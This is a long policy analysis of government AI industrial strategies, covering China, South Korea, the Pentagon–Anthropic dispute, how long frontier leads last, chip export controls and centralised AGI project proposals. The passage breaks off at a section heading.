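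Government and private funds both invested in the same firm in 4,115 cases, and the government invested first in about 71 per cent of them. Beraja and colleagues think private investors treat the government's choice as a sign that a firm is promising or fits official policy. Private money followed more often when officials had picked the firm directly than when public money had reached it through another fund, which supports this view. But the order could also simply reflect a preference among government funds for investing earlier. The study describes who invested in which firms and can't show how the firms would have done without the money. Beraja and colleagues say that more evidence is needed on whether the returns justify the cost, and that officials with so much discretion may be open to corruption. Corruption and waste plagued the Chinese state chip funds that came before the national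 AI fund, according to The Wire China's *Are Government Stakes the Key to AI Sovereignty*.

All three studies cover the period before large language models dominated the industry. Police video is of little use for training a model that writes text and code. Developers can collect much of the text and code they need from the internet, and their scarcest input is advanced chips. A government could still provide health records or other data that nobody else has, but the facial-recognition estimates don't show how much this would help a language model.

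### China's national team

In November 2017 China's science ministry named four companies to a "national team" for AI and assigned each a field: self-driving cars for Baidu, city management for Alibaba, medical imaging for Tencent and speech for iFlytek. The ministry added SenseTime, a facial-recognition company, in 2018 and ten more companies in 2019, including Huawei and Xiaomi. Each company was supposed to build a platform that others in its field could use. Most already led their fields, so the title was more like official recognition than a rescue or a start-up grant.

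In September 2026, China's leading open-weight models came from Xiaomi, Z.ai and Moonshot AI. Only Xiaomi was on the national team, and the ministry had chosen it for smart homes. DeepSeek, whose R1 model made Chinese AI famous in January 2025, wasn't on the team either. Alibaba was on the team, and its Qwen models are among the most widely used open-weight models in the world. But iFlytek and SenseTime, the two specialist AI companies among the team's first five members, did not become the leaders in language models.

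The officials do not deserve all the blame for this. DeepSeek and Moonshot did not exist until 2023, and Z.ai started only a few months before the ministry completed its list, so no list of established companies could have included them. The ministry was also choosing companies for particular uses of AI, before anyone knew how much general-purpose language models would matter.

The newcomers differ a good deal in how much public money they had:

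- **DeepSeek** grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund run by Liang Wenfeng. High-Flyer used its own money to buy about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips before the United States restricted their export in October 2022. There is no public record of a state fund investing in DeepSeek before R1. Premier Li Qiang invited Liang to a meeting on the day the model came out, by which time DeepSeek had already built it.
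- **Moonshot** raised its early money mainly from private venture funds and Alibaba, which had bought about 36 per cent of the company by 2024. A member of the national team therefore helped to pay for it, but as a commercial investor.
- **Z.ai**, formerly called Zhipu, came out of Tsinghua University, a public institution. Funds connected with Beijing, Hangzhou and other cities invested in it, alongside Alibaba, Tencent and private venture funds.

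Z.ai is the best candidate for a leading language-model company that the Chinese state helped to create. But private investors were interested early on, so it might have grown without money from city governments.

All three companies also benefited from policies that did not single them out. Public universities trained most of their researchers. Chinese internet controls and licensing rules keep ChatGPT and similar foreign services away from ordinary users, and OpenAI cut off Chinese developers in 2024. Reduced foreign competition gave every domestic developer a large home market, much as Napoleon's blockade did for cotton spinners in northern France. The Chinese state probably had a large influence on whether Chinese companies would lead in China, but much less on which ones would.

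### South Korea's contest

South Korea set out to choose its leading AI companies through a contest. Its science ministry launched the contest in June 2025 to build national AI models that reach at least 95 per cent of the performance of the world's best, according to Nam (2026) in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*. The government lends chips to the competing teams and periodically eliminates some of the teams.

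| Date | What happened | Teams still in |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Ministry chose five teams | LG AI Research, Naver Cloud, NC AI, SK Telecom, Upstage |
| January 2026 | Naver Cloud and NC AI went out | LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage |
| Early 2026 | Start-up Motif Technologies filled a vacant place | The same three and Motif |
| August 2026 | Motif went out | LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage |
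| February 2027 | Ministry due to choose two finalists | Not yet known |

Naver, the country's largest search company, lost its place partly because its model used a component from Alibaba's Qwen, and the ministry wanted models that Korean teams had trained from scratch. Motif was eliminated even though its model scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, the highest score outside the United States and China, according to The Korea Times' *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (2026).

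The ministry assigned only 40 of its 100 points to benchmarks (standard tests of what a model can do). Experts awarded another 35 and users 25, partly for how useful the model was and how widely it would spread. A different team came first in each category. 이 (2026) reports in *LG AI 'K-엑사원 2.0', 中 딥시크 따라잡았다...한국형 소버린 AI도 성장중* that LG passed in third place despite the lowest benchmark score of the four. SK Telecom led with 70.6 points and Upstage had 69.9. The four totals averaged 68.9, so Motif must have scored at least about 65, no more than five or six points behind SK Telecom. A modest change in the weights could have produced a different result.

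Motif objected, but the choice was not obviously wrong. A data company had offered to raise some contestants' scores on particular tests, 서 (2026), in *[단독] 과기정통부, '벤치맥싱' 논란에 독파모 3차 평가 보완 검토…"벤치마크 비중 낮춰야* reports. Artificial Analysis found no evidence that any model had systematically memorised answers, but it sees only a model's output, which can't reveal everything about how a developer trained it. A government that wants hospitals and factories to use a model also has good reason to care about more than test scores. If the aim is to match the world's best, though, dropping the contestant that had come closest on the main international index is hard to defend.

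The contest has helped Korean developers in some ways. In January 2026 the best Korean model scored 32 on the index and the world's best scored 51. By August the scores were 47 and 63, narrowing the gap from 19 points to 16, according to 이 (2026), in *독자 AI모델 업스테이지·SKT·LG 3곳 다음 단계 진출…모티프는 고배*. The Korean score rose from about 63 to 75 per cent of the leader's, still well short of the 95 per cent target. But the ministry was citing the 47 scored by Motif's model, which it had just eliminated. The state had let Motif in earlier in the year and lent it chips, so it may deserve some credit for the score.

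By December the gap looked far wider. On a new version of the index, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 66, while Upstage's Solar Pro 4 scored 14, SK Telecom's A.X K2 scored 9 and an LG model scored 8, according to ITHome's *韩国政府宣称自研 AI 达海外付费服务九成性能，实测却与前沿模型最高差 58 分*. A.X K2 had scored at least 31 on the old version in August, so the harder tests must account for most of its fall. Whether a country meets a percentage target such as South Korea's therefore depends heavily on which test officials use.

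The government has begun to doubt the contest's design, and a vice-minister has spoken of moving away from picking only a few winners. A separate frontier project is due to start in March 2027. Nam (2026) reports in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* that the state plans to invest about $3.5 billion in it, most of it for 10,000 of Nvidia's newest chips, and that participating companies must match the money. The contest's two finalists will get the first offer to take part. The contest may therefore matter more for access to this much larger programme than for the chips it lends now.

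No company has gone out of business after being eliminated from the contest. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia’s $1 billion investment fuels Naver’s AI factory pivot* reports that in November Nvidia was due to pay $1 billion for a stake of about 4.5 per cent in Naver, which plans to build data centres with Nvidia's chips and up to $9 billion from the investment firm Brookfield. Segye Ilbo's *LG·SKT·업스테이지 독파모 3파전…최종 2팀 2027년 초 선정* (2026) values six months' use of the government's chips at about 40 billion won (roughly $30 million) for each remaining team. Naver's money is for infrastructure and not specifically for models, but it shows that a large company can lose the contest and still raise far more capital than the winners receive from it.

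The government can also create demand for Korean models. Three consortia are due to launch a public service called "AI for Everyone" on 15 December. At least half of each consortium's model use must come from foundation models that its own members designed and trained in South Korea, and at least another 30 per cent from other Korean companies' models. These quotas will bring the developers users and experience even if foreign models are better. They resemble China's battery rule more than South Korea's industrial drive of the 1970s, when firms had to prove themselves in export markets.

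### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. All four were already among the leading American developers, and the money was small compared with what they were earning or raising elsewhere. By the end of 2025 Anthropic's revenue was running at about $9 billion a year, and the full $200 million would have been about 2 per cent of that. In the early 1960s, by contrast, the government was almost the only buyer of American chips.

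A dispute in early 2026 tested whether the government could damage a leading company by excluding it. Anthropic's terms barred the military from using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets without human control. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose, and argued that a supplier shouldn't decide how the armed forces operate. Anthropic replied that the models were not reliable enough for such weapons and that the law had not caught up with what AI surveillance could do.

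On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said he would designate the company a "supply-chain risk", a label the government had previously used against foreign suppliers. The same day, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a separate designation under another law, so Anthropic remained shut out of Pentagon contracts while that case continued.

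Anthropic's executives told the court that the government's actions could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue, and that some customers had already paused or changed deals. Companies in a lawsuit have a reason to emphasise their losses, but the fear was plausible. Hegseth had said that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Amazon and Google, both military contractors, supply much of Anthropic's computing. If the government had enforced that statement in full, Anthropic could have lost the machines it needs to train and run its models.

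The cloud companies kept working with Anthropic outside military contracts, and its annualised revenue rose from about $14 billion in mid-February to more than $30 billion in early April. The Claude app reached first place among free iPhone apps in the United States the day after the ban, so the publicity may have brought Anthropic some customers. By October Anthropic was one of the companies providing tools to the Genesis Mission, and in early December it had the highest-scoring model on the Artificial Analysis index.

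The exclusion may still have slowed Anthropic's growth, but losing the military as a customer was not enough to remove a leading developer from the frontier when private demand was growing this quickly. A smaller company that depended on government orders, or one whose cloud suppliers had followed Hegseth's statement exactly, might not have survived.

### Who would lead without the support?

Police contracts in China probably changed the ranking of facial-recognition companies somewhat, because they gave some firms data that helped them pull further ahead. Among today's language-model developers, only Z.ai clearly had public institutions and money involved early enough that they could have made a similar difference, and nobody has measured the effect.

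The Pentagon's contracts and most places on China's national team went to companies that had already succeeded. Officials who pick this way will rarely back a complete failure, but they add little to a lead that private customers and investors already fund. They also miss newcomers, as China's officials could not have chosen DeepSeek in 2017, and South Korea's admitted Motif late and dropped it within seven months.

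Public support probably has the best chance of changing who leads when it supplies something companies can't get elsewhere. In facial recognition, this was police video. For South Korean developers, it could be the frontier project's 10,000 chips, since few could afford so many alone. The choice of finalists in February could then decide which company leads in South Korea, even if none catches up with the leaders in the United States or China.

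## Would a lead won by a state AI programme last?

No state AI programme has yet put its sponsor at the frontier, so no one can measure how long such a lead lasts. The closest evidence is how long American companies, and the United States as a country, have stayed ahead with mostly private funding.

### How long AI leads have lasted

Epoch AI combines the results of more than 50 tests into one capabilities index. OpenAI's GPT-4 held first place for 352 days after its release in March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it. From then until June 2026, 17 models led the index, including Claude 3 Opus, for a median of about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 led the longest of these, at 98 days.

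A company's lead can last much longer than a model's, because a developer's new model often replaces one of its own in first place. When OpenAI's o1 took the lead in December 2024, it replaced the company's o1-mini, which had led for 96 days, so OpenAI led for at least 194 days in a row. Any higher score also counts as a new lead in the index, even if the difference is within the margin of error.

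The United States has led in frontier AI for longer than any single American company has. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 was American, and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. This small lead has lasted for years because American developers have released better models by the time Chinese developers match the earlier ones.

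Open-weight models, many of them Chinese, have followed a little more closely. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI found the most recent date on which the leading model at the time was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The average lag was four months, or six if the open-weight model had to score strictly higher than the earlier leading model. An earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months. The true gap may be larger, since open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them harder for the public ones.

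Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives more recent figures for particular skills, with a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities in October 2026 and about seven months in September on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs. These figures do not show that the overall lag has grown since May, because open-weight models may always have been weaker at these skills.

Percentage gaps can make the American lead look much smaller. Bloomberg Intelligence put Chinese models 6 per cent behind in June, down from 9 per cent in May, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, put the gap at about 3 per cent in October. But in late November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1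 Pro, scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Kimi's score was 28 per cent lower. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its tests, and Chinese models did slightly worse on the new ones.

Easy tests don't show which models are more capable. *La IA china acorta distancias* (El Financiero, 2026) reports that Bloomberg Businessweek asked seven models to build the same online coffee shop, and most produced a site that worked perfectly. Moonshot's Kimi K3 did it for $11.91 and Anthropic's Fable 5 for $48.99. The Chinese model was good enough for the job, which is often all a customer needs. One San Francisco start-up cut its monthly AI bill from $1 million to $100,000 by moving most of its work to a Chinese model. A country can therefore keep its lead at the frontier and still lose customers to a country with cheaper models.

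### How rivals catch up

Rivals learn some of what they need from developers' papers and blog posts, and from open-weight models, which anyone can study directly. Knowledge also spreads when staff move. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which released the model that ended GPT-4's year-long lead. Moves between American companies do not help China, but 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees in China and that a growing number stay there to work.

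A follower also pays less. Suppose a training run costs $400 million today and the cost of reaching the same level of capability halves every eight months. A developer that waits eight months pays $200 million and already knows the goal is achievable. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds that leading developers pay high prices for the newest datasets and practice tasks, which suppliers often sell more widely and cheaply a few months later.

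Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A follower sends the leading model millions of questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers and any visible reasoning. Anthropic has accused several Chinese developers of doing this on a large scale. In February 2026 it attributed about 13 million exchanges with its models to MiniMax, and in September it attributed 151 million to Alibaba. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny relying on distillation.

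American developers now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect people harvesting it. Anthropic says early evidence suggests this has cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. OpenAI says its own testers used to recover hidden reasoning in 54 per cent of attempts and now succeed in under 1 per cent. Both companies are judging their own defences, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around them. Hiding the reasoning gives less protection in programming, because the customer's computer has to receive the code and commands to run them. A rival can therefore copy the sequence of actions and check whether the code works.

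Theft could erode a lead faster than any of this. In *The Project*, part of his 2024 *Situational Awareness* essays, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that China could take American developers' methods and model weights almost at will. This was his assessment of their security rather than a report of a particular theft.

### How much the followers gain

ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much AI compute as Chinese ones, counting what Chinese laboratories rent abroad. On past trends, that should produce a lead of about 13 months. The think tank estimates that distillation shortens the lead by about 6.5 months, which leaves it close to the one Epoch AI observes. 80,000 Hours gives the same compute ratio and a lag of 6.5 months, so it probably isn't an independent check.

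This estimate is fragile because the evidence on distillation is scarce. If 16 times the compute is worth only nine months, distillation and the other channels may account for just two months. Chinese developers might also use their compute more efficiently, which would look like a gain from copying. ChinaTalk doubts that they do, because a laboratory with more compute can run more experiments and so should find more improvements.

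If the estimate is right, the American lead would be 13 or 14 months without rivals closely following American work. A state programme that cut off every channel they use might therefore double the current lead, but it would still be much shorter than the four-year American nuclear monopoly.

### Compute and chip controls

Compute is the main reason to think a lead could last. A rival can copy a method in weeks, but it can't build data centres or chip factories that quickly.

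Extra compute adds to a lead only slowly, though. Sixteen is four doublings, so if every doubling of the compute ratio is worth the same, each one adds about 3.25 months:

lead in months ≈ 3.25 × log₂(compute ratio)

A compute ratio of 32 would give a lead of about 16 months instead of 13, before rivals close any of the gap. To double the country's compute, a government might have to spend roughly as much as the largest American technology companies do. Halving the rival's compute would have the same effect on the ratio and might cost the government much less.

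The United States is trying to do this with export controls. Chinese companies cannot freely buy the best American chips, but many have rented them in data centres elsewhere in Asia. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department released a rule to restrict such rentals, and it took effect three days later, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if they know it will provide a large amount of computing to companies based in China, Macau or any country under a US arms embargo.

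The threshold equals the maximum computing power of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Isambard-AI, the British research computer, has about seven times as many chips. The rule counts linked data centres together, so a company can't avoid the threshold by spreading its work across them. The rule also covers customers that train or supply models for Chinese companies, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, unless the recipient is American.

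There are early signs of an effect. Tom's Hardware cites reports that Asian data centres have spare capacity and that Z.ai has delayed releases because it has less access to advanced chips. It forecasts that tighter controls and better defences against distillation could widen the gap to nine months. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence, so some may continue as before until mid-February 2027.

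Controls also have gaps. Inspectors and journalists cannot see inside most data centres, and some of Nvidia's most advanced chips recently turned up in one that China Telecom uses, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access*. Policy can change quickly too. The November rule formally abolished the AI Diffusion Rule, a broader set of controls that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 but nobody enforced. The new rule is interim, and the department is taking comments until 18 January 2027, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026).

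Over a longer period, export controls may help China's chipmakers. DeepSeek is adapting its software to Huawei's chips, which gives Huawei a demanding customer and more production to learn from. Huawei is still far behind Nvidia. By Tom's Hardware's figures, Huawei's next chip will perform 2 quadrillion low-precision calculations a second, compared with 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin. Huawei could make up part of the difference by using more chips, if Chinese factories could produce enough of them.

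### What secrecy could add

A government could also keep its best model from rivals. If Chinese developers gain six months by closely following American models, and American developers hold each model back six months longer, the models available for Chinese developers to learn from would be about six months older. ChinaTalk therefore expects longer release delays to preserve the real gap between the countries, and perhaps widen it, even though the public would see American models later.

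American developers already keep their best models internal for a time. ChinaTalk estimates that this adds about two months to the lead that public release dates show.

A state programme that released nothing would almost completely prevent rivals from distilling its models, but it would earn nothing from customers. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI and Anthropic together earn about ten times as much as China's six leading AI companies, and that income helps pay for compute. Secrecy wouldn't erase what rivals already know or stop them from doing their own research.

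### If AI speeds up AI research

AI systems that did much of the work of improving AI could make a short lead far more valuable. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute both estimate that the length of task a leading model can complete has recently been doubling about every four months. If capability, measured this way, doubles every *D* months and a rival is *L* months behind, the leader is ahead by a factor of

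2^(*L*/*D*).

If capability doubles every four months, a rival four months behind has half the leader's capability. If the doubling time fell to one month, the same lag would amount to four doublings, and the leader would be ahead by a factor of 16.

| Doubling time | Rival 4 months behind | Rival 7 months behind |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 times | 3.4 times |
| 2 months | 4 times | 11 times |
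| 1 month | 16 times | 128 times |

The lead in the middle column is still only four months, so acceleration alone doesn't make it last longer. The calculation assumes the rival speeds up too once it reaches the same capability. If instead the leader starts one doubling ahead and its doubling time falls to one month while the rival's stays at four, then after a year the leader has made 12 more doublings and the rival three. The gap grows from one doubling to ten. At four months per doubling, the rival would need another 40 months to reach the level the leader had at the end of that year.

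A rival with less compute might well be unable to speed up its research as much, since AI systems that do research need chips both to run on and to test their ideas. But if the rival could download or steal a model that did research well, it might speed up sooner than it could have with a model of its own.

Measurements so far show much less acceleration than the one-month example. Anthropic says Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic's own models made these ratings. Even if AI did that 26 per cent instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would take 74 per cent as long, which would cut a four-month doubling time to about three months. Reaching one month would require AI to remove three-quarters of the time. This estimate is rough because AI can also do extra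 experiments that nobody would otherwise have run, and because today's four-month doubling time already includes some help from AI.

OpenAI said in September that its systems had reached the level of a research intern, able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. However, people still intervened in over half of the successful tasks that took its agents four to eight hours, and they set the research priorities.

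Acceleration sustains itself only if each improvement in AI speeds up research enough to bring the next one sooner, without more staff or chips. Improvements usually get harder to find, so the help from AI has to grow faster than the difficulty. Cunningham and co-authors concluded in September 2026 that AI does not yet speed up research enough for this. Anthropic's figure rose from under 1 to 26 per cent in six months, so their conclusion may soon be out of date and is worth rechecking.

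### Is AI like the atomic bomb?

Aschenbrenner predicted that the United States would have some form of government AI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected the leading laboratories to merge more or less voluntarily and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. He thought that a lead of months could be decisive in war and that only a government could protect it from Chinese spies. By early December 2026 the laboratories were still separate companies and their main agreement with the White House was voluntary, but his deadline had not passed.

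Gibbons thinks the nuclear comparison usefully draws attention to the danger of leaving enormous decisions to single individuals. But she cites an argument that nuclear weapons have no equivalent to the public release of a model that people can use for almost anything and improve further. AI companies give customers in many countries access to their models, while governments do not let rivals examine their nuclear weapons.

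Chessen and Martell (2025) argue in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* that advanced AI will be a general-purpose technology rather than a wonder weapon. They expect attempts to restrict the knowledge to fail and to slow American progress, and they would prefer a public, civilian programme modelled on Apollo. Kantor and Whalley found few spillovers from Apollo spending, which weakens the case for that model. Chessen and Martell's stronger argument is that national power depends on how widely an economy uses a technology, in which case a lead of a few months in building it matters less.

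The historian Adam Tooze (2026) contrasts the funding of AI with that of the Manhattan Project in *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد*, a translation of his Financial Times column. He describes the Manhattan Project as a model of state-run industrial policy, while AI grew out of the search and advertising businesses of private companies, which used their own cash at first and increasingly depend on Wall Street.

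These objections don't refute Aschenbrenner's prediction. Chessen and Martell argue that a secret project would be unwise, but a government could still pursue one. However, some of the differences they and the others describe would affect how long a government project's lead lasted.

A government that took over the leading private laboratories today would start about seven months ahead of China, with much of the science already public. The Manhattan Project also began after scientists had published the discovery of fission, but nobody else was close to a working bomb. But public money might make the lead more secure. If investors lost confidence and American companies cut their spending, the compute advantage would shrink, but a government could keep paying.

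AI's many uses would make a lead harder to hold. A government can keep a bomb in storage, but an AI developer has to let people use its models to earn money from them, and any user could train a rival model on the outputs. The range of uses also gives more countries and companies a reason to catch up. Several countries that could have built nuclear weapons chose not to, but they seem unlikely to give up a technology that their hospitals and factories could use.

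A lead in running advanced AI is less secure than a lead in nuclear bombs was, because someone who steals a model's weights needs only the computers to run it, while a bomb design is no use to a thief who can't make the plutonium.

AI developers need chips to train each new generation of models and to run existing ones, so export controls have repeated chances to work, and the leader can't stop investing without losing its lead. A finished nuclear bomb needs some maintenance, but a country doesn't have to outspend its rivals every year to keep it. Compute is the closest AI equivalent to the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford, except that private companies sell it and rivals can sometimes rent it.

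Together, these differences make a lead of several years unlikely unless AI research accelerates much more for the leader than for its rivals. A lead of around a year is plausible if chip controls and secrecy both work.

### Signs that leads are getting longer

People in Washington often want a larger lead over China before they would accept slower AI development at home. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking several of them how large the lead would have to be, and none had a clear answer. Unless they choose a number in advance, almost any new result can seem to show that the lead is too small.

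The best sign of a longer lead would be a lag that keeps growing when measured the same way each time. A single lag of nine months would not be enough, because China's lag has ranged from four to 14 months since 2023. It would be more convincing if Chinese developers took nine months to match the best models of late 2026 and then a year to match those of late 2027. The tests should include private questions, which developers can't practise on.

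Public release dates could understate a lead. Suppose American developers finish a model in January but hold it until July, and a Chinese developer matches it the following January. Release dates would show a six-month lead when the real lead was a year. Independent evaluators working inside the companies could record when each model first reached a given level of capability.

Comparing mathematics with programming should also show why a gap has grown. American defences hide reasoning better than they hide code and commands, so if the defences are responsible, Chinese models should fall further behind in mathematics than in programming. Falling behind by a similar amount in both would suggest that the shortage of chips is the cause. Training takes months, so the effects of the November rule may not be visible before mid-2027.

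If the leader's doubling time shortens and more staff and compute can't explain the change, that is a sign that AI is accelerating its research. If followers' doubling times shorten as well, the leader's advantage in capability will grow but its lead in months may not.

The clearest evidence against lasting leads would be a Chinese model trained entirely on Huawei chips, with little help from American models, that was still no more than seven months behind them.

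## Would a single government AI project concentrate power, and could its design prevent that?

A centralised project would be a single government-led effort that absorbed or displaced the other frontier AI developers in a country or alliance. Nobody has tried one, so the arguments about it rely on reasoning, older programmes and a few recent disputes over what a government can make AI companies do.

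### Merging the developers or buying into them

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that at least matches people at almost all intellectual work. Despite the name, the Commission proposed funding leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies through long-term contracts, which Congress could do without merging any of them. In *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), the consultancy Gladstone AI examined whether the United States could protect such a project and concluded that spies and saboteurs could get at existing data centres far too easily.

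Other proposals concern ownership. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the largest AI companies to pay a one-time 50 per cent tax in shares. According to Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* (2026), a hostile reply, a public fund would then have votes and board seats and could block decisions it judged harmful. Ackerman calls for nationalisation and describes AI as a weapon of mass destruction. President Trump has said he will look into public stakes. Dolan, a Reuters columnist, writes in *Automatic for the people?* that officials reportedly asked OpenAI and other companies about giving up shares voluntarily.

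Kalash (2026) argues in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* that nationalisation usually starts with stakes, contracts and control over computing, and that for AI it has already started. Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said it might be better if AGI were a government project, but that this did not seem "super likely".

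Government stakes in AI developers would concentrate control without necessarily concentrating the industry. If the government took half the votes in each of five developers, they would still have separate engineers and machines, and the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a measure of market concentration, would not change. But one shareholder could block decisions in all five. A small non-voting stake, one of the options Kalash describes, would give the government a share of the profits without changing who controls the company. Any stake also gives the government a financial interest in companies it is supposed to regulate. By Dolan's figures, its 10 per cent stake in Intel rose in value from $10 billion to $50 billion in less than a year.

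### Could a president create one alone?

Congress could set up a centralised project by law and compensate the companies' owners. A president acting alone would be in a much weaker legal position. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. Within two months the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to seize them.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA) might offer a way round this problem. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that the government regularly uses the Act to move its own orders to the front of a supplier's queue. The Act also gives the president a much broader allocation power to decide who gets materials, services and facilities, and on what conditions.

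Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) notes in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that a government might use the Act to take so much compute that nobody else could train a frontier model. Suppose cloud companies have a million suitable chips and the project needs 300,000. A priority order would get the project its chips first and leave 700,000 for everyone else. To stop rival training runs, the president would also have to use the allocation power to restrict the use of those 700,000.

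It is unclear whether the law allows this. Presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, so courts have had little chance to define its limits. The Act also says that the president may control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only after finding that it is scarce and essential to defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without serious disruption. A chip shortage might satisfy that test, but a wish to stop private companies from training models probably would not. Courts are sceptical when officials claim vast powers from vague wording, although Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation clause arguably helps the government.

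The government came close to testing the Act on an AI company in February 2026. Three days before the ban on Anthropic's products, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act to obtain the company's Claude models on the Pentagon's terms. He might have meant getting access without Anthropic's contractual restrictions or making the company retrain the model. Joel Dodge, a lawyer who specialises in industrial policy, said in Associated Press' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026) that either would be unprecedented. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026) reported that Senator Elizabeth Warren accused the administration of using the Act to "extort American companies".

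According to Lawfare, the administration apparently dropped the threat by the end of the week and punished Anthropic by other means, so no court ruled on the Act. Rozenshtein points out that a threat can work without a ruling if a company believes it. Anthropic held out, but other leading developers had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work.

Companies could also pool their efforts by agreement. In June 2026 Trump used the Act to let munitions makers work together in ways that competition law might otherwise forbid, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Leverages Defense Production Act To Boost Munitions Collaboration Within Industry*. AI developers could choose to share chips or staff under a similar agreement. The provision allowing such agreements is permanent. When Hegseth made his threat, however, the Act's powers of compulsion were due to expire at the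 end of September 2026, so any later order would depend on Congress extending them again.

### What competition prevents

The most detailed comparison of one project with several is Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, guesses that merging the projects would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, but stresses that nobody should feel confident either way.

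One of its premises is that rival developers can expose each other's abuses. They have the expertise to notice when a competitor's model behaves suspiciously, and they gain by saying so. Suppose each of four rivals has a 20 per cent chance of discovering that a developer has secretly trained its model to favour the company's boss. If their chances are independent, there is a 59 per cent chance that at least one will find out. To do as well, a single project would need an inspector with a 59 per cent chance of discovering the same thing.

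Such an inspector might exist. An inspector inside the project could examine the model's weights and training records, while rivals usually see only its answers. Rivals that use similar tests would also miss similar problems, so four of them may catch far fewer than the calculation implies. The inspector's weakness is that it would depend on the government that runs the project.

Forethought also argues that a monopoly has less reason to sell access. Competing companies lose customers if they don't offer good models at reasonable prices. A single project could keep its best systems for itself and leave the rest of society with much weaker ones. It could also break a promise to sell access without losing customers to a rival. Competition doesn't guarantee access, since private developers already keep their best models internal for a time, but they can't wait long while a competitor is selling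 something similar.

The remaining premise about power is that a president can work closely with one project more easily than with five. The project would gain access to the government's money, intelligence and legal powers, and the executive would gain a developer with no independent interests. Separate companies can refuse a request, as Anthropic did.

### Elected governments and private owners

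Supporters of government control can reply that a president is at least elected. An AI company's chief executive answers mainly to shareholders, and sometimes controls enough votes to ignore them. Mondaq's *The Compulsion Paradox And The Pentagon-Anthropic Spat* describes the Pentagon's view that Congress, the courts and the chain of command should hold the military to account, rather than a supplier's contract.

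Courts restrained the executive in Anthropic's case. A federal judge in California later ruled that the Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk in retaliation for its public criticism, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*. But that case needed a plaintiff with its own money, lawyers and customers. If Anthropic had been a division of a government project, the president could have replaced its head, and there might have been no lawsuit.

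A secret AI project could run for years before an election gave the public a real say in it, because voters can judge only what they know about. The Manhattan Project was so secret that Truman, after nearly three months as vice-president, did not get a full briefing on it until almost two weeks after he became president.

Private development could still concentrate power badly. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that a handful of powerful companies already train the frontier models. Rising costs could reduce their number further, though Forethought doubts that only one would remain. If a frontier project cost $100 billion and the market brought in $250 billion, two equal competitors would each take in $125 billion and could both survive, provided competition didn't push prices down too far. Reason argues that people overestimate how long corporate dominance lasts, and cites the teenagers who left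 Facebook after politicians had begun to treat it as a permanent utility. But Facebook's parent company stayed extremely powerful, partly because it had bought Instagram.

### Security and haste

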